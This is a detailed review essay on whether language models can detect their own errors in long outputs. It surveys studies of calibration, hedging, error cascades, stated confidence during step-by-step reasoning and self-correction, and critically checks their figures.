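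In long text, a single confidence score for the whole text can't show a reader which sentence to check, and two samples can differ without either being wrong. A model may also find a claim probable only because it fits an earlier error, as happened with the firm and the tower in Rory Byrne's biography. The theory of semantic calibration also gives reason for doubt, because it predicts calibration only where a model can estimate what its answer will mean before writing it.

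The argument implies both that accuracy falls when answer options are removed or the task gets longer, and that confidence becomes a worse guide to which outputs are wrong. These predictions are easy to confuse. If accuracy and confidence fall together, the model has become less capable, but its confidence is as good a guide to its errors as before. Some experiments that skeptics can cite measure only accuracy, so they don't test the second prediction.

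### What a list of options contributes

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models in October 2026 on three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45 years old. In one format, the models matched the texts to three labels giving each writer's age and gender. In another, they estimated each writer's age without labels. Lee counted an estimate for the youngest writer as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. The texts run against stereotype, because the teenager wrote formally and the 45-year-old wrote casually about hockey tickets. The table gives results for the teenager's text.

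| Model | Chose the right label | Estimated the age correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 appears to judge age well when it is given labels to match, but not when it has to name an age itself. Labels make the task easier because a model that places the two adults correctly has also placed the teenager, and random guessing is right a third of the time. But Lee doesn't report the model's confidence in its unlabelled estimates, so the comparison covers only accuracy, and it rests on three short texts about one topic.

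Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness even when the models had the labels. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.27 to +0.12 across the six models. In the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of its matches right but stated an average confidence of 88%. A constrained format evidently doesn't guarantee good self-assessment, which complicates the contrast between constrained and open-ended tasks.

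A game in the forum report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tests self-assessment more directly. The model receives a question and either answers it or hands it over to a teammate whose past results it has been shown. If it hands over the questions it would get wrong, the team's accuracy rises above its own. Eight of eleven models improved the team's accuracy this way on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on factual questions with short answers.

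Those two sets of questions differ in subject as well as format, so the researchers swapped the formats, writing a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and most models did considerably worse on the science questions without options.

A gain in team accuracy depends on more than self-knowledge, so this result supports the skeptics less strongly than it first appears. A model can judge well which answers it knows and still pass on too many questions or too few. It may also change its answer between the initial test and the game, and a new guess has at least a 25% chance of being right when there are four options but almost no chance when the answer is an obscure name.

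The researchers therefore also computed the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in the initial test. A correlation of 1 means the model chose to answer exactly the questions it had got right, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation varied much less between formats, and most models did better than chance on all four sets of questions. The researchers conclude that models don't need the options to draw on their own confidence.

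The highest score, however, was only 0.32. A model that initially got 50 of 100 questions right would score 0.32 if it then kept 33 of those 50 and 17 of the 50 it got wrong. Some of even this success may come from surface cues such as question length. Removing the options seems to have impaired the use of a weak signal more than the signal itself. If self-assessment does get worse outside constrained tasks, long text is a better place to look for the cause.

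### The same facts asked singly and in a paragraph

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of length most directly, by requesting the same facts in long and short answers. Its questions are built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and cover people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each of about 4,000 long-answer questions lists the facts that the answer must include. For example, one asks for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. More than 20,000 short-answer questions each ask for one such fact. Listing the facts keeps the comparison fair, because models would otherwise write about different things.

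To establish what each model knew, the researchers asked it every short question five times with random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong, and as known if at least one was right. They then had the model answer in both formats, telling it to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of. GPT-4o labelled each point in the answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

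The table gives percentages for short answers first and long answers second. A "firm" statement is one made without expressing uncertainty.

| Model | Unknown facts flagged as uncertain | Firm statements that were right | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 76.7 / 73.7 | 97.4 / 87.9 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 / 6.0 | 84.2 / 76.9 | 95.1 / 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8 / 1.0 | 86.7 / 75.3 | 97.4 / 96.1 |
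| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.9 / 0.8 | 78.6 / 73.7 | 95.5 / 94.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 / 1.1 | 63.3 / 58.0 | 89.2 / 81.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.9 / 0.8 | 75.2 / 70.2 | 92.5 / 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 / 2.2 | 58.8 / 52.7 | 89.7 / 78.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.4 / 1.9 | 72.9 / 66.3 | 92.6 / 83.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.1 / 4.0 | 47.8 / 48.7 | 85.5 / 79.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.8 / 2.8 | 68.9 / 63.2 | 92.2 / 84.7 |

No model flagged more than 6% of its unknown facts in either format. Eight of the ten flagged more in short answers than in long ones, though the difference for Qwen2-7B is negligible. The two GPT models flagged more in long answers. These figures are weak evidence that the ability declines with length, because a rate of 3% has little room to fall. The models almost never reported ignorance, even when told to and even in answers about a single fact.

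Models' flags were justified more often in long answers than in short ones. About 32% of GPT-3.5's flags in long answers fell on facts it didn't know, compared with 3% in short answers, and nine of the ten models showed the same pattern. This counts against the skeptics' argument. The percentages are low partly because a fact counts as "known" even if the model gets it right only one time in five, so hedging on it counts as a false alarm. "Unknown" facts also include those on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and such errors may leave no sign of uncertainty for the model to report.

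Accuracy suffered more clearly. Nine of the ten models made less accurate firm statements in long answers, and all ten stated fewer of their known facts correctly. The largest fall in accuracy, from 86.7% to 75.3%, belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its published figures don't fit together. Yang and colleagues also report the share of all facts that a model handled properly, by stating a known fact correctly or flagging an unknown one. Call this share $E$. If the model knows a fraction $k$ of the facts, states a fraction $K$ of those correctly and flags a fraction $U$ of the rest, then

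$$E=kK+(1-k)U$$

For Claude, $E$ is 84.7% in short answers and 72.0% in long ones. Solving for $k$ gives 87% and 75%, although $k$ should be the same in both formats because they should cover the same facts. Some of the drop in $E$ may therefore come from a difference in the facts or how they were classified. For GPT-4, $k$ is 85% in both formats, so the drop in $E$ from 84.2% to 76.9% is more reliable evidence that a model gets facts wrong in a paragraph even when it can get them right if asked about them separately.

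The difference between formats was sharper when the researchers tried to teach the models to hedge. With ten examples of hedged answers in the prompt, Llama-3-8B flagged 86% of the facts it didn't know in short answers, but only 12.5% in long ones. The success in short answers came mostly from indiscriminate hedging, because the share of known facts the model stated correctly fell from 89% to 23%.

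Training to flag uncertainty transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. After training on short answers, Llama-3-8B flagged 39% of unknown facts in short answers and 13% in long ones. After training on long answers, it flagged 41% in long answers and 71% in short ones, though it also stated fewer known facts correctly. Mistral-7B showed the same asymmetry. The probes that Obeso and colleagues built also transferred better from long replies to trivia than the reverse. This asymmetry is better evidence for the skeptics than the results for untrained models, since it suggests that reporting uncertainty in a paragraph requires something that models don't learn from short questions.

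All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may abstain more readily. In Lee's experiment, GPT-4o never declined to assign the labels, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the same company released about two years later, declined in 15 sessions. Some of its refusals included the explanation that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, never declined.

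### One score for a text or one for each claim

A single confidence score for a long text is ambiguous. A score of 70% could mean that there is a 70% chance that the whole text is right, or that 70% of the text is right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* by treating correctness as a matter of degree. Their methods estimate how likely an answer is to reach each level of quality, in the form "I am x% confident that this answer is y% correct".

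The researchers got these estimates in two ways. In one, the model graded its own answer several times on a scale from 0 to 5. In the other, they sampled further answers and measured how similar these were to the original. The table gives the correlation between expected and actual quality, averaged over five models from the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 period.

| Task | Similarity between samples | Model's own grades |
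|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need a long answer | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Questions answered by a list of names | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Open-ended explanations | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| News summaries | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Comparing samples became less informative as the tasks became more open, as skeptics would predict. Two good summaries can emphasise different parts of a story, so a difference between them needn't indicate a mistake. The models' own grades were weak indicators of quality throughout. Measurement may account for some of the decline, though, because no confidence method can closely track an unreliable quality score. GPT-4 judged the quality of everything except the lists, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores don't reliably match human opinion on more subjective tasks.

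Scoring separate claims avoids some of this subjectivity. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write biographies and answer other factual questions at length. GPT-4o split the replies into claims and checked each against Wikipedia and Google results. Calibration was generally worse for single claims than for whole replies. On biographies by Llama-3-8B, for example, the best method had an expected calibration error of 0.10 for claims and 0.06 for replies.

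Averaging confidence over a whole text can hide errors in a model's confidence on individual claims. Suppose a biography makes ten claims. The model gives 90% confidence to five of them, of which three are true, and 50% to the other five, of which four are true. Its average confidence is 70% and seven of the ten claims are true, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the text as a whole. But it is overconfident by 30 points on the first five claims and underconfident by 30 points on the rest. A reader who checked the claims with the lowest confidence first would start with the group that contains fewer errors.

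The best method overall counts how many other sampled replies support a claim. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84 across all seven models and three sets of questions. This is close to semantic entropy's average of 0.79 on short questions, so the results show that models have some usable signal in long text. Asking the models to rate each claim from 0 to 10 worked less well, particularly for small models. On biographies, Mistral-7B's ratings had an ECE of 0.45, compared with 0.11 for Llama-3-70B.

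Zhang and colleagues calculated these AUROC figures by pooling claims from different replies. A method can therefore score well by giving high confidence to every claim about a famous person and low confidence to every claim about an obscure one. A high score may not mean that the method can identify the wrong sentences in a single biography, which is what its reader needs.

### Finding the errors within one response

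A model might write two responses of ten claims each. In the first, on an easy subject, it gives every claim 95% confidence and gets nine right. In the second, on a hard subject, it gives every claim 40% confidence and gets one right. Pooling all twenty claims gives an AUROC of 0.90. But within either response every claim has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores don't help find the errors.

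Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured discrimination in both ways. They built a benchmark called SALT, in which each problem has exactly one right output made up of many small units. Its six main tasks are:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
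- predicting what a Python function will return
- deducing from logical formulas which variables are true
- replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing in order all the words in a passage that belong to some category, such as colours.

The tasks contain 1,748 problems and almost 55,000 units. A program checks every unit against the known answer, so no language model has to grade anything. The researchers tested more than 50 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured confidence mainly from token probabilities, which worked better than P(True) and stated confidence.

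Within a single response, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect output better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single units. This suggests that they can help a person decide which line to check, but are often nearly useless for finding the wrong number in it.

The program compares each unit with the exact answer by position, so if a model leaves one word out of a list, every later word is in the wrong place and counts as an error. The model may be rightly confident that it copied those words correctly, but its confidence is then scored as a failure to tell right units from wrong ones. When Amit and colleagues realigned the outputs to allow for gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They consider such shifts a possible reason why single units do worse than lines, a difference that was small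 for DNA and much larger for lists of words. Shifts are unlikely to be the only cause, because right and wrong units also had heavily overlapping confidence in matrix multiplication, where an answer has only about three entries on average.

Calibration also worsened over the course of a response. The expected calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, which suggests that confidence did not fall with it. Engineers can correct much of this if they have marked examples from the same task. Replacing each raw score with the success rate of examples with similar scores kept the calibration error low through most of the response, but made discrimination worse.

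SALT tests length and fine detail but leaves out most of what makes a task open-ended. A matrix has no alternative wordings, and the model doesn't choose its contents. SALT also didn't test probes or agreement among repeated samples, the methods that have produced the best results on long factual prose. The low scores on SALT are therefore a warning about token probabilities, and a better method might still find the same models' errors.

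### Earlier errors and later ones

Errors in SALT tended to cluster. When about 15% of the earlier units in a response were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. That correlation alone doesn't show that errors cause further errors, since a hard problem or a weak model would produce many errors anyway.

To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers edited the models' own partial answers to the DNA task. A model has to write T for A, A for T, G for C and C for G. Each output letter depends on one input letter, so a mistake at the tenth position gives no logical reason for a mistake at the fiftieth. The experiment had three steps:

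1. Take a partial answer that a model has written and choose the next position as the target.
2. Change some of the earlier letters, making right ones wrong or wrong ones right, and leave the original problem as it was.
3. Have the model write the target letter, and compare the result with what it writes after its unedited partial answer.

In about 51,000 runs, making earlier letters wrong lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting earlier letters raised it by 12 points. The share of correct letters in the whole partial answer mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell as partial answers got longer, but almost all of the drop occurred within the first 67 letters.

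The experiment supports the claim that later text depends on earlier text, even in a task whose logic doesn't require it to. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models' confidence fell after the edits. The edits were also random, whereas a model's natural mistakes may be of particular kinds and in particular places. Still, if an early error makes later ones more likely, failing to catch it does more harm than leaving one unit wrong.

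### Reasoning that improves answers and hides doubt

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same design and size, one trained to reason and one not, and ordinary models with and without a prompt to think step by step. Reasoning improved calibration and raised precision, the share of output units that were right, by a relative 78.2%. But it lowered AUROC by a relative 23.3%, which would take a score of 0.80 down to 0.61.

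The median losses in the paper's appendix are much smaller than 23.3%. AUROC fell by about 2% with step-by-step prompting, 5% in models trained to reason, and 11.6% with both. A 5% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.76. The evidence supports the direction of the effect reasonably well, but 23.3% is a poor guide to its usual size.

Part of the loss may arise because the researchers measured confidence only on the tokens of the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. A model that has already worked out "135" in its reasoning only has to copy it, and it will copy a wrong result with as much confidence as a right one. Any uncertainty would show up in the reasoning. Reasoning may also remove the easy errors, leaving mistakes that are harder to distinguish from correct answers.

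The calibration gain doesn't show better self-knowledge either. In a statistical analysis of the SALT results, higher accuracy accounted for the entire gain. An overconfident model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence gets a lower ECE just by being right more often.

A much larger set of answers shows what long reasoning does to other confidence measures. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, collected 685,000 responses from open-weight models to questions in science and mathematics, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to graduate-level physics. The models reasoned at length and then gave a number or judged whether a proposed option was correct. The researchers compared four measures:

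- Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had no meaningful relationship with correctness in ordinary assistant models. Some reasoning models did better, most notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family on the hardest questions.
- P(True) was close to 100% for almost every answer in several models, and it didn't track correctness either.
- A measure that multiplies confidence scores for all the tokens shrank towards zero as responses grew longer. If each of 200 tokens scores 0.98, the product is below 0.02, however good the answer.
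- The share of ten sampled responses that reached the same final answer was a reliable guide to correctness.

The result for P(True) contrasts with what Kadavath and colleagues found: their largest model was well calibrated on this measure when it judged short answers. Müller and colleagues suggest that a model commits to one line of reasoning before it judges the result. But their models also had assistant training, which they found pushes token probabilities towards the extremes. The comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of seeing a long argument for the answer.

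The one measure that held up depends on a short final answer. A program can easily count how many of ten chains of reasoning end in the same number, even if the chains differ in every sentence. A summary or a policy memo has no such final answer, and Müller and colleagues warn that the method is difficult or impossible to apply to open-ended questions. Huang and colleagues found weak correlations for explanations and summaries, which shows this difficulty in practice.

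### How much of the gap comes from grading

Grading long text is error-prone, and wrong labels make a confidence measure look worse than it is. Amit and colleagues worked out by how much. Suppose that right and wrong claims are equally common and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random. A measure whose true AUROC is $A$ will then appear to have

$$A_{\text{measured}}=A-\varepsilon\,(2A-1)$$

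With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect measure appears to score 0.90, while one that only guesses still scores 0.5, so label noise lowers the best measures' scores the most. Trivia has an answer key and long text usually doesn't, so label noise alone could make measures appear to perform worse on long text.

In Obeso and colleagues' results, semantic entropy scored 0.10 lower on long factual replies than on trivia, but grading errors could explain the whole drop. Their human annotator disagreed with 16% of the labels checked. If that share of the labels on long replies were wrong at random, the trivia score of 0.81 would fall to 0.81 − 0.16 × 0.62 = 0.71.

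That estimate is probably too generous. With 16% random noise, even a perfect detector would score only 0.84, yet the best probe scored 0.90 on the same replies. Either fewer than 16% of the labels were wrong, or the probe, which was trained on labels from the same grader, had learned to reproduce some of the grader's mistakes. On long medical replies, semantic entropy's score fell to 0.60. For noise alone to explain that, about a third of the labels would have to be wrong. Noisy grading can plausibly explain some of the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it.

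SALT avoids this kind of noise and still finds weak discrimination within responses, though it tests matrices and letter sequences rather than prose. UNCLE uses prose, but it relies on GPT-4o for grading and covers only older models. The evidence is therefore strongest for the limited claim that, in long outputs, a model's stated confidence and token probabilities are poor guides to which details are wrong. It is much weaker for the skeptics' broader claim that the model has no usable signal, since trained probes and agreement among samples both do well on long factual text.

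## Whether a model notices an error while it is still writing

When a language model writes a false statement partway through a text, its confidence might fall, giving the model or a monitor a chance to catch the mistake. Or the statement might make further false statements more probable, so that confidence stays high while the text gets worse. People who credit models with self-knowledge expect the first outcome to happen often enough to be useful. Skeptics expect the second, and the way models produce text gives their view good initial support.

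### How a false statement affects the next one

A model gives a text of $T$ tokens a probability by multiplying its predictions for each token:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula treats earlier tokens the same way whether they are true or false. With invented numbers, the biography of Rory Byrne might go wrong like this:

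1. Before it names Byrne's profession, the model gives 40% to "architect", 35% to "engineer" and 25% to "footballer". The entropy of this distribution is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options.
2. The sampling procedure draws "architect" and adds it to the text. The text contains no record of how close the choice was.
3. The model now predicts how a sentence about an architect continues. It gives 90% to "firm" and 10% to "practice", and the entropy is 0.33.
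4. The firm makes a landmark tower more probable, and the tower makes an award more probable.

The low entropy in the third step is reasonable, since "firm" is a likely word in a sentence about an architect. But entropy here measures how well the word fits the preceding text, which is already wrong.

A model could still notice the error despite this mechanism. When it predicts a later token, it can draw on its activations at earlier positions, which may carry information about how close the choice was. A false statement can also contradict something the model has learned, and training can teach a model to write "wait, that's wrong". Experiments are needed to find out how often any of this happens.

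### More errors in later sentences

Long texts tend to get less accurate as they go on. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, found this in 183 ChatGPT texts that people had checked claim by claim, and in texts by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models of that time. They also asked each model about its claims one at a time. Several of the stronger models endorsed nearly the same share of their true claims, and rejected nearly the same share of their false ones, wherever those claims appeared in the text, although the number of false claims grew as the text went on.

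This pattern fits the skeptics' account, but biographies also tend to begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones. When Tu and colleagues added a "none of the above" option, ChatGPT was more likely to withdraw its endorsement of a true claim the later the claim had appeared. It seems to have been less sure of those facts even outside the text, as we would expect if they were more obscure. But giving models relevant documents made their texts more accurate, and accuracy still declined as the texts went on. Obscurity probably explains part of the decline, but we can't tell how much from position alone.

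### The first fabrication and the ones that follow

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) separates the first false claim in a run from the false claims that come directly after it. The study covers open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, all without a reasoning mode. Claude used web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported.

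In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the largest, with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. Multiplying these figures shows that the chance after a false claim fell from roughly 80% to 50%. The largest model therefore made fewer errors in both cases, but an error was a stronger sign that the next claim would also be false. Chakrabarti tried to control for the difficulty of the topic by using only responses that mixed true and false claims. This helps, but one part of a response can still be harder than another.

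The paper's broader claim is that "bigger language models are less reliable". The table shows its results for Qwen3 on open-domain questions. The last two columns are approximate because they combine a starting rate and a relative rise that Chakrabarti estimated with different statistical models.

| Parameters | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Implied rate at the end | Rise in points |
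|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model has the fewest false claims at both the start and the end of its text. Its rate of false claims rises the most in relative terms mainly because it starts so low, and it rises by fewer percentage points than the 4-billion model's. The headline is therefore misleading, but the data do show that a good opening is a poorer guide to the rest of the text in larger models. Someone who checks the first paragraph from the 32-billion model would expect about one claim in nine to be false, but near the end more than one in four are.

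### What the model's own uncertainty misses

To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one, which the paper calls an oracle. For each possible next token $v$, let $\delta(v)$ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the oracle's. Averaged over the tokens the model might write, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

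The first part comes from the average disagreement. The second, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies between tokens. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 97% and 3%, while the oracle gives them 99.99% and 0.01%. The model's entropy is only 0.13 and the average disagreement is 0.14, but the risk is 0.96. Almost all of the risk comes from the second word, to which the model gives 300 times the oracle's probability. The model's low entropy makes it look confident, but it will still write that word 3% of the time.

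At the first false claim in a text, entropy, average disagreement and risk all rose. Entropy then fell by half within one token, while the other two took three to five tokens to do so. This supports the skeptics' prediction that a model's uncertainty disappears before the problem does. But five tokens are only a few words, so disagreement can't keep signaling an error across a page unless later text raises it again. The quick drop in entropy also may not be specific to errors, since the rest of any name is easy to predict after its first few letters.

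The causal test had three steps:

1. The oracle ran alongside the model and compared their predictions at every token.
2. Where the two disagreed by more than a set amount, a program made the tokens with unusual disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement the same.
3. The model continued writing, and the verifier checked all later claims.

This reduced the rate of later false claims by 35% to 74% across six models. When the program intervened only between one false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of second fabrications. These effects are large, but the program also steered the model away from words that a stronger model considered unlikely, so it may have corrected the later claims directly, without breaking any influence from the first one. A cleaner test would change only the first claim, as Amit and colleagues did with letters in DNA sequences.

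Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy on 2,858 first fabrications and the 10,900 that directly followed them. It was 28% to 34% lower on the later fabrications in all four Qwen3 models tested, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In the 8-billion model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore catch a smaller share of the later fabrications, which make up most of the total. But these averages cover only false claims. If semantic entropy also fell on true claims late in a text, a lower threshold could still separate true claims from false ones as well as before.

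Obeso and colleagues' probes could predict, to a useful degree, whether claims in long replies were correct, even though correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Chakrabarti therefore goes too far in concluding that the risk is "invisible to the model itself" because the definition of the risk involves the oracle. The evidence counts mainly against detectors that use output probabilities or repeated samples.

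### Stated confidence at the moment of a mistake

Some agent systems ask a model to state its confidence after each step and use that confidence to decide whether to go back. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether stated confidence falls when the model makes a mistake. Four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated how likely it was that the step was right and that everything so far was right. Theron kept only the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the failures weren't simply due to problems beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each of the 2,017 faulty solutions.

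The models' confidence in their work so far hardly moved at the first wrong step, where it averaged from 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. It dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, compared with 4.1% of its sound steps at the same depth, and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated on-track from off-track steps with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Without that control, the step number alone would have given about 0.70, because every step after an error counted as off track and later steps are more likely to come after one.

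In a second experiment, Theron cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both stated confidences with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Theron also did this after correct steps. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Sound step, 95% | Sound step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
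| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The low number helped after a wrong step but hurt after a sound one. Both effects mostly grew when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if confidence was below 50%. Phi-4 then recovered from 38.5% of its errors, but Llama's success rate after sound steps fell from 76.2% to 53.4%.

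The models responded to the confidence number almost regardless of whether the preceding step was wrong. With the extra instruction and a confidence of 10%, Llama started to backtrack in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a sound one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. If the models could distinguish wrong steps from sound ones, they would presumably have backtracked more often after the wrong ones.

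Inserting doubt therefore pays only if something else can find the errors. Let $g$ be the gain in accuracy after a wrong step and $h$ the harm after a sound one. Inserting doubt at flagged steps raises accuracy if the share of flags that are correct exceeds

$$\pi^*=\frac{h}{g+h}$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, $g$ is 10.2 points and $h$ is 13.0, so at least 56% of the flags must be correct. The threshold is 36% for Qwen and 67% for Mistral.

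This is strong evidence against relying on stated confidence during generation in models of this size. Theron didn't measure token probabilities or activations, so the study can't rule out that the models had some internal sign of their errors. The models may have been unable to judge the steps, they may have been biased toward what they had already written, or their stated confidence may not have reflected their internal uncertainty. Theron suggests showing a model the same steps in a fresh prompt to distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out models with more than 15 billion parameters and those trained to reason at length, which have more opportunity to revisit earlier steps.

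### Recovery from planted errors

Larger models sometimes correct errors in their reasoning without being prompted. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, such as a moved decimal point or a multiplication changed to division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers with and without the planted error.

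| Model | School problems, unaltered | With error | Competition problems, unaltered | With error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

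DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to reason at length, lost almost no accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such training, still solved more than two-fifths of the altered school problems. The smallest models usually failed, which is broadly consistent with Theron's finding that models recovered from between 3% and 21% of their own errors without intervention. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, since the best recoveries came from larger models or reasoning models, which Theron didn't test.

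A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, however. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, a problem sets overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the altered solution changes this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B worked out the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself. The model only had to compare its text with the prompt a few lines above, which wouldn't help it catch a false profession in a biography.

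A model's own errors also arise differently from planted ones. The model writes a word because it gave that word a fair probability, so its own errors are usually fairly probable continuations. An error that another model inserts may be one the tested model would have given a low probability. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this could make recovery "artificially simple", and suggest planting wrong continuations that are probable under the tested model.

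Kumaran and colleagues provide direct evidence of this difference for short trivia answers. They measured how well Gemma 3 27B distinguished right from wrong answers using $d'$, a statistic that is 0 when a judge can't tell two groups apart and grows as the judge gets better. It was 1.67 for the model's own answers. For wrong answers supplied by the researchers, it was 2.57 when the answers were plausible and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. The model was also less inclined to label an answer correct when the answer wasn't its own. Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how well a model would catch its own errors in ordinary use, especially when the planted errors are crude.

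Recovery can also depend on which model wrote the earlier text. QwQ, another reasoning model, got 66.4% of the altered school problems right when it continued its own text, but only 24.0% when it continued a solution that a different model had begun. Silver and colleagues suggest that its self-checking depends on a familiar writing style.

### Asking a model to correct itself

Another approach is to let the model finish and then ask it to review its answer. Much of the early doubt about this comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023). The models in that study answered, criticised their answers and tried again, without outside feedback or hints about what to look for. Silver and colleagues recount that the models struggled to correct their reasoning and often did worse after the attempt. A second attempt may not help a model that can't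 tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it will sometimes replace the right ones. The models in the study are now several generations old.

The answer format affects what happens when a model reviews its answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in free-answer and multiple-choice form and had them review their answers up to five times. The models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

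When the models wrote free-form answers, the first one or two reviews corrected a fair number of mistakes. Later reviews increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy levelled off or fell. When the models chose from answer options, they kept their right answers and most of their wrong ones.

This complicates the skeptics' contrast between constrained and open-ended tasks, because errors were harder to correct in the constrained format. Part of the difference may have little to do with self-knowledge, since a free answer can change in many more ways than a choice among four options. The free answers were also short, and the questions were about ambiguous pronouns and common misconceptions. Rahmani and colleagues therefore tested the effect of answer options more than the effect of long text.

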